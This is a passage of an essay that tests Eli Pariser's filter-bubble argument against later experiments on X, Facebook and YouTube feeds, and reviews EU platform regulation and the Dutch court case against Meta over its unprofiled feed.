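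Targeted advertising also makes it harder for political opponents to answer each other. In 2010 a conservative group ran television advertisements that falsely accused a congressman, Pete Hoekstra, of refusing to sign a pledge against new taxes. Because Hoekstra could see the advertisements, he was able to respond by showing the stations the signed pledge, and they stopped running them. If a campaign shows a claim only to a few thousand selected people, its rivals and journalists may never learn of it. Pariser thought disclosure could solve this problem.

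Recent measurements of X, formerly Twitter, don't show the friendly world Pariser expected. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one and found that the algorithm increased toxic content by 39% and polarising content by 32%. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the posts that the same users would see under each setting. Politics hadn't disappeared from the algorithmic feed, where it made up 50% of posts, compared with 47% in the chronological feed. But the share of posts from news outlets was only 11% in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one, while activists and entertainers gained share, so editors did lose ground, as Pariser predicted.

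*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes how Facebook changed its ranking in 2021 to make political and civic news less visible. This comes closer to the disappearance of public issues that Pariser feared, but the company made the change to everybody's feed, regardless of what each user clicked on.

In *The Facebook Friend in the Plastic Bubble*, his review for Reason, Jesse Walker (2011) objects that Pariser's whole argument lacks a baseline. People have always filtered the world, he says, so Pariser needs to show that the average internet user is more enclosed than before. Pariser praises editors for mixing worthy stories with popular ones, but doesn't ask how many readers skipped the worthy ones. Walker also denies that personalisation isolates people. A Methodist Democrat in Baltimore who watches birds and loves Elvis will meet different people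 through each interest, so the internet is "a city of crossroads", not the city of ghettos Pariser describes. Walker even uses the BP story against the book, arguing that if Google gave such different pages to two women with the same politics, it wasn't sorting them by ideology.

Pariser anticipated part of this in chapter 2, where he considers the claim that a softball teammate's political rants will broaden a Facebook user's views. He replies that friends tend to resemble one another, and that software can learn to show a friend's posts about football while hiding the rest. A filter could therefore hide friends' differing views one subject at a time. This answers the claim that varied friends are enough, but it doesn't supply the missing baseline. Walker cites two economists who found no sign that the internet was becoming more segregated, but their study came out in 2010, too early to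 provide much evidence about the personalised search that Google had introduced the previous December.

### What happens to political attitudes?

If filter bubbles polarise people, weakening a bubble should make the people in it less polarised. The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources. This did not measurably change the users' attitudes, according to the review of the field in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Andrew Guess and colleagues gave users of both platforms a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their polarisation and political attitudes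 did not detectably change.

In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study in a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking around the election, which reduced the spread of unreliable news during the experiment. The comparison group was therefore not using Facebook's usual algorithm. This seriously weakens any conclusion about how much misinformation Facebook's ranking normally spreads. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, though a more typical algorithm might have had a larger effect.

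In a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues showed people real videos on an imitation of YouTube, with recommendations that were either balanced or deliberately slanted. Even the slanted recommendations had only limited effects on opinions about policy, though people used the site only briefly.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests why switching an algorithm off might do so little. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

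| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of priorities matching Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off changed none of these significantly. That comparison included 3,759 people, three times as many as the comparison in the table, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. But people who had chosen a chronological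 feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which could also explain the asymmetry.

The result resembles the you loop, because an early recommendation leads to a choice that shapes later feeds. But the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, including Democrats, so it did not simply reflect users' existing views, although it did favour activists from each user's own side. The AI-agent audit likewise found that X showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content than their chronological feeds did. A platform that pushes everyone in one direction can change opinions without putting each person in a separate bubble. The experiment found no effect on party allegiance or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

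Users' hostility did change when researchers changed the tone of their feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension moved posts containing at least four of these kinds down the feed for some participants and added more such posts for others.

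A week later, people who had seen fewer such posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in 2025, equate these shifts to about three years of change in US attitudes. However, they measured the shifts the day after the experiment ended, and the effects on anger and sadness had already faded. The extension let them run the experiment without X's permission. Platforms rarely agree to such tests, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

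This is evidence that ranking can make partisans dislike each other more by showing them hostile posts, rather than by limiting their exposure to opposing views. Adding opposing views has had mixed results. Christopher Bail and colleagues had Twitter users follow an automated account that reposted messages from the other side. The users' existing attitudes hardened, according to the summary in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of responses to fake news. Piccardi and colleagues cite another field experiment in which contact with the other side's content reduced polarisation. Seeing opposing views may therefore not have the calming effect that Pariser hoped for.

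### From individuals to a whole society

All of these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. The participants still talked to friends who used the ordinary algorithm and read posts by people who wrote for it. If that algorithm shows angry posts to more people, politicians have a reason to write angrier posts, and people in both groups of an experiment will read them. Comparing the two groups can't detect any effect that they share.

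The same is true of what journalists produce. Pariser writes that in 2004 the Chilean newspaper *Las Últimas Noticias* began following up stories that drew many clicks and dropping those that drew none. Someone who switched to a chronological feed for seven weeks still wouldn't see the stories that reporters never wrote.

Surveys of individual attitudes also can't detect whether voters are taking part in a common argument. Two voters' feelings towards the opposing party may stay the same even if the voters have heard entirely different claims about the candidates. To test Pariser's warning, researchers would need to find out whether voters know the same facts and recognise each other's arguments, and whether campaigns can answer what their opponents tell the public. None of the experiments on feeds measured this.

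Researchers can simulate a change that affects everyone at once, but the result depends on their assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which people see only the prominent accounts they have already reposted. Engagement falls on average, and attention spreads more evenly across those accounts instead of concentrating on the few that similar users favour. However, the model keeps existing relationships fixed, while the experiment on X suggests that much of the algorithm's lasting effect comes from changing whom people follow.

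## What did the book ask for, and what was done?

In chapter 8, the last of *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser takes his model of a better internet from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander's *A Pattern Language* describes a "city of ghettos", where people live only among others like themselves and some get stuck in a subculture that doesn't suit them. In a "heterogeneous city" everybody mixes, but every district ends up much the same. Alexander preferred a "mosaic of subcultures", in which neighbourhoods have a strong character and people can easily move between them. He argued that people need support from others who share their values, and also need to see many ways of living before they can choose one. Pariser wanted online communities to work like this, so he didn't want to abolish niches or make everyone read the same things.

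### Advice to users

Pariser compares people's online habits to those of mice, which are easy to trap because they follow the same short route up to thirty times a day. He admits that he checks the same three or four sites himself. He advises readers to vary their habits, because someone who likes opera, comic books and South African politics is harder for software to classify than someone who likes only one of them. He also recommends erasing cookies regularly and learning some programming, so that citizens can judge the software that affects public life. If a program draws electoral districts, for example, the winning party may depend on whether it groups voters by city, ethnic group or natural boundary.

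Pariser doubted that people could opt out altogether. Many services work badly in a private browsing window, and Google uses location and other signals even on a new laptop with nobody logged in. Hannak and colleagues found in their audit that location measurably affected Google's results but past clicks did not, so erasing cookies would probably have made little difference.

Pariser thought it more useful to choose services with simple, visible rules, and recommended Twitter over Facebook. Twitter users in 2011 saw everything posted by the people they followed, in chronological order, while Facebook's rules were opaque and seemed to change almost daily. With simple rules, a company also has fewer default settings to choose, and defaults strongly influence what people do. He cites organ donor rates of 10 to 15% in countries where people must tick a box to join, and over 90% in countries where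 they must tick a box to refuse.

Twitter did not keep its simple rules. Gauthier and colleagues note that it introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016. In January 2023 it dropped an unpopular decision to open on the algorithmic "For you" tab, and Fortune (2023) reported that the website would reopen on the tab the user had last chosen. By then Elon Musk owned the company, which he later renamed X. In November 2025 X began using its AI system, Grok, to rank even the posts in the "Following" tab, which come from accounts the user follows. According to Social Media Today, the app also went back to opening on "For you", even for people who had closed it on "Following". Musk said that the chronological order was still available, but the following February a reporter for PiunikaWeb (2026) couldn't find it in the Android app.

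X now publishes much of its ranking code, which Twitter did not do in 2011. Peter Mick, a user who reviews each release, listed some of the weights from December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. A predicted "like" adds 0.708 points to a post and a predicted "not interested" subtracts 55.72, so one predicted "not interested" cancels about 79 predicted likes. The public code lacks at least one switch. Few users could predict their feeds from such a list. Pariser anticipated this problem when he wrote that transparency also requires users to understand intuitively how a system works.

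### Requests to companies

Pariser ended his 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, by appealing to the engineers from Google and Facebook in the audience. He compared the web to newspapers in 1915, before journalists had developed professional ethics. He asked the engineers to build a sense of civic responsibility into their algorithms, make the rules visible, and give users some control.

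In Chapter 8, Pariser wanted companies to appoint independent ombudsmen, as *The Washington Post* did in 1970, and to show users what the companies had inferred about them and how they used that information. Users could then correct an outdated profile, such as one that still described them as surfers or Democrats. A news site might also display a map of which articles other visitors were seeing.

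Companies objected that people would exploit a public algorithm. Pariser replied that open systems are harder to exploit, and pointed to the security of Linux, the open-source operating system. The comparison is doubtful because programmers can repair a security flaw once somebody finds it, but a person who knows that replies raise a post's rank can exploit that rule even if the code has no flaw. X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and its published code describes a rule that ignores predicted replies when ranking those posts.

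Pariser proposed giving users control through a slider on search results and on Facebook's feed, running from "only stuff I like" to "stuff other people like that I'll probably ...". Ping Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* They showed 102 Americans political articles one at a time until each person had voted 30 of them up or down. Half could also see which topics and political positions the software thought they preferred, and could change them with sliders.

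The researchers scored articles from −2 (extreme liberal) to 2 (extreme conservative) and measured extremeness as the average distance from zero. Among people whose recommendations were fairly or very extreme at first, extremeness fell by about 0.4 with the sliders and hardly changed without them. Among people who began with the least extreme recommendations, it rose by 0.15 with the sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. The variety of political positions shrank by about the same amount in both groups. Recommendations can become less extreme without becoming more varied, as when uniformly centrist articles replace uniformly liberal ones. The sizes of the changes in extremeness are uncertain because each group sorted by initial extremeness had only 34 people, split between those with and without sliders.

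Pariser also wanted an "Important" button beside "Like", so that Facebook could promote news that people valued but did not enjoy. He told Democracy Now! that MoveOn might campaign for it and that the campaign could be "winnable", since Facebook was considering verbs besides "Like". In 2016 Facebook added reactions such as "Sad" and "Angry", which make it easier to respond to bad news, but no "Important" button. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. Finishing an article indicates more interest than clicking on it, but people also finish articles they don't consider important, such as celebrity gossip.

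### Designing for surprise

Pariser also asked engineers to design for serendipity by showing people subjects outside their usual interests and, as in his *Blade Runner* example, testing whether a profile is wrong. He accepted that this would reduce clicks in the short term, and suggested a Serendipity Prize for systems that held readers' attention while introducing them to new ideas.

Diversifying recommendations may lower the click rate only slightly. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a 53-day trial in which people could switch between standard recommendations and a more diverse ranking. They clicked on 65% of the standard recommendations and 62% of the diverse ones. They changed their settings 248 times, and the researchers concluded that diversity works best as an option.

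Stray, Baker and colleagues ran a competition rather like the one Pariser had imagined, although its main aim was to reduce hostility between political opponents (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. One entry added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics, matched to subjects the user already followed. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

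On average, the five algorithms shrank the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These changes are small enough to suggest that platforms could adopt such rankings without losing much use. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences, and the experiment found no effect on their knowledge of the news, which Pariser cared about at least as much as hostility.

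Some newer tools let people design a whole feed. Bluesky, a social network, lets outsiders build feeds that any user can choose, and *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one that recommends academic papers. In *Bonsai* (2025), El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues built a tool that turns a plain-language description into a Bluesky feed once the user has approved the feed's sources and ranking priorities. According to iGeeksBlog's *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed*, X sells a simpler version in which Grok builds a timeline around interests the user names.

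These tools offer much finer control than Pariser's slider. They are good at creating the separate neighbourhoods of Alexander's mosaic but less good at connecting them, because people can request only what they have already thought of. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", independent filtering services that users could plug into their social media accounts. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes his example of a filter from a group of universities that would vouch for the reliability of sources. Such a filter could introduce people to subjects they would not have requested, though only if they chose to install it.

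### Requests to governments

Pariser did not want governments to decide what filters should show. Sunstein had once suggested requiring websites to show readers both sides of an argument, but later changed his mind. Pariser was also sceptical, because he thought regulating editorial ethics would inhibit experimentation.

He also opposed the Do Not Track list that the US Federal Trade Commission was then considering, which would have let people opt out of online tracking in one place. He thought the choice would probably be all or nothing, and sites that made money from tracking might stop working for anyone on the list. People would then leave the list, and companies could cite the departures as proof that nobody minded being tracked.

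Pariser asked for people to have control over their personal data, based on the Fair Information Practices that a US government department recommended in 1973. People should know who holds their data and how it is used, be able to stop companies from reusing it for another purpose, and be able to correct mistakes. Whoever holds the data should keep it secure. He also wanted the law to treat personal data as a kind of property that people keep an interest in even after handing it over, and he wanted a US agency to oversee its use.

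The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains versions of all four principles, though it treats data protection as a fundamental right rather than a form of property. This is not evidence of the book's influence, because the principles were nearly forty years old when Pariser repeated them. He also noted that European law already came much closer to them than American law did, although by many accounts enforcement was worse.

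The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, deals with ranking directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and, where they offer several options, to let users easily switch between them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with over 45 million users in the EU, to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling. TikTok introduced one in 2023 (Gutelle, Tubefilter, 2023), and the European Commission says Facebook and Instagram also offer one.

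### The Dutch case against Meta

This option is all or nothing, and a platform can make it unattractive, which is the weakness Pariser saw in Do Not Track. EU DisinfoLab (2025) described how Instagram users on Android had to go through several menus to find the unprofiled feed, lost access to direct messages while using it, and got the personalised feed back whenever they reopened the app.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this design. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of feed and make the option directly accessible, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day. The judges reasoned that making people choose again each time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it introduced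 them for most users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

On 10 March the appeal judges upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. According to their judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta did not dispute the breach in that appeal any longer, but it still disagreed with the finding and planned to contest it in full proceedings. The judges did not decide whether Meta could remove functions from the unprofiled feed, because Bits of Freedom's claims did not cover this. In May Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. Fabbri writes that if Meta wins, it may restore the version that users elsewhere in the EU still have. The European Commission had not issued guidance on how platforms should design the option when he wrote in July 2026.

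The case also shows the limits of the audits that the Act requires. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Meta's auditors had reported that the option was "directly and easily accessible" on Facebook and Instagram. The Amsterdam court found that on several parts of both platforms it was not. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience these controls.

### Political advertisements

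In chapter 5, Pariser proposed that campaigns immediately disclose all their online advertisements and whom each one targets. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must keep public archives of the advertisements they carry. A separate EU regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and information about who paid for them and how they were targeted. It also restricts the use of personal data to choose the audience.

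Before the EU's regulation on political advertising took effect, Google and Meta announced that they would stop carrying political advertisements there. Campaigns can therefore no longer make secret claims through paid advertisements on those services, but they also lose one way of reaching voters like the one in Pariser's example, who hardly notices the election.

### Will people use the controls?

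Giving people a choice achieves little if they keep the default. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's algorithmic feed, the default in 2023, though some may have preferred it. *Recommended Selves* notes that users often do not want to state their preferences at all. The slider study does not show how many people would use such controls unprompted, because the researchers sent participants to the slider page after every five articles. In August 2025, three years after the EU had adopted the law, the European Commission was still looking for researchers to measure how often people use these settings.

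Pariser knew about this problem. He wrote that people accept defaults because they are busy and trust that whatever everyone else does is fine, not because they are stupid. He also wrote that options exist only to the degree that people notice them, and compared Facebook's settings to those of a video recorder that takes an afternoon to program. This is a good argument for visible, lasting choices like the one the Amsterdam court ordered. But even with such a choice, many people will probably keep the default, so whoever sets it will decide most of what they see.

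### Who decides what is important?

Several engineers and technology journalists told Pariser that software should not promote civic subjects, because nobody is entitled to say what is important. One suggested that it would be unethical for Google's engineers to value some kinds of information above others. Pariser replied that they do this all the time, since every ranking puts some things above others. In his slides for a June 2011 lecture at the London School of Economics, he put the phrase "Algorithmic Paternalism" right after a remark by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that people want Google to tell them what to do next.

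Pariser also questioned what companies mean by giving people what they want. Clicks show only what people want in the moment, and he told Democracy Now! that the best media give people's longer-term selves a slight advantage. This argument weakens the charge of paternalism when people have stated their long-term goals, but it is less convincing when an editor or engineer has to guess them.

Pariser did not want to return to a few all-powerful editors, who he said had overlooked stories as important as the genocide in Rwanda. He admired Yahoo News, where editors chose some stories for everybody and software chose the rest. The "Important" button would go further by leaving the judgement to users. But somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give an "Important" relative to a "Like", and Pariser leaves that decision to the company.
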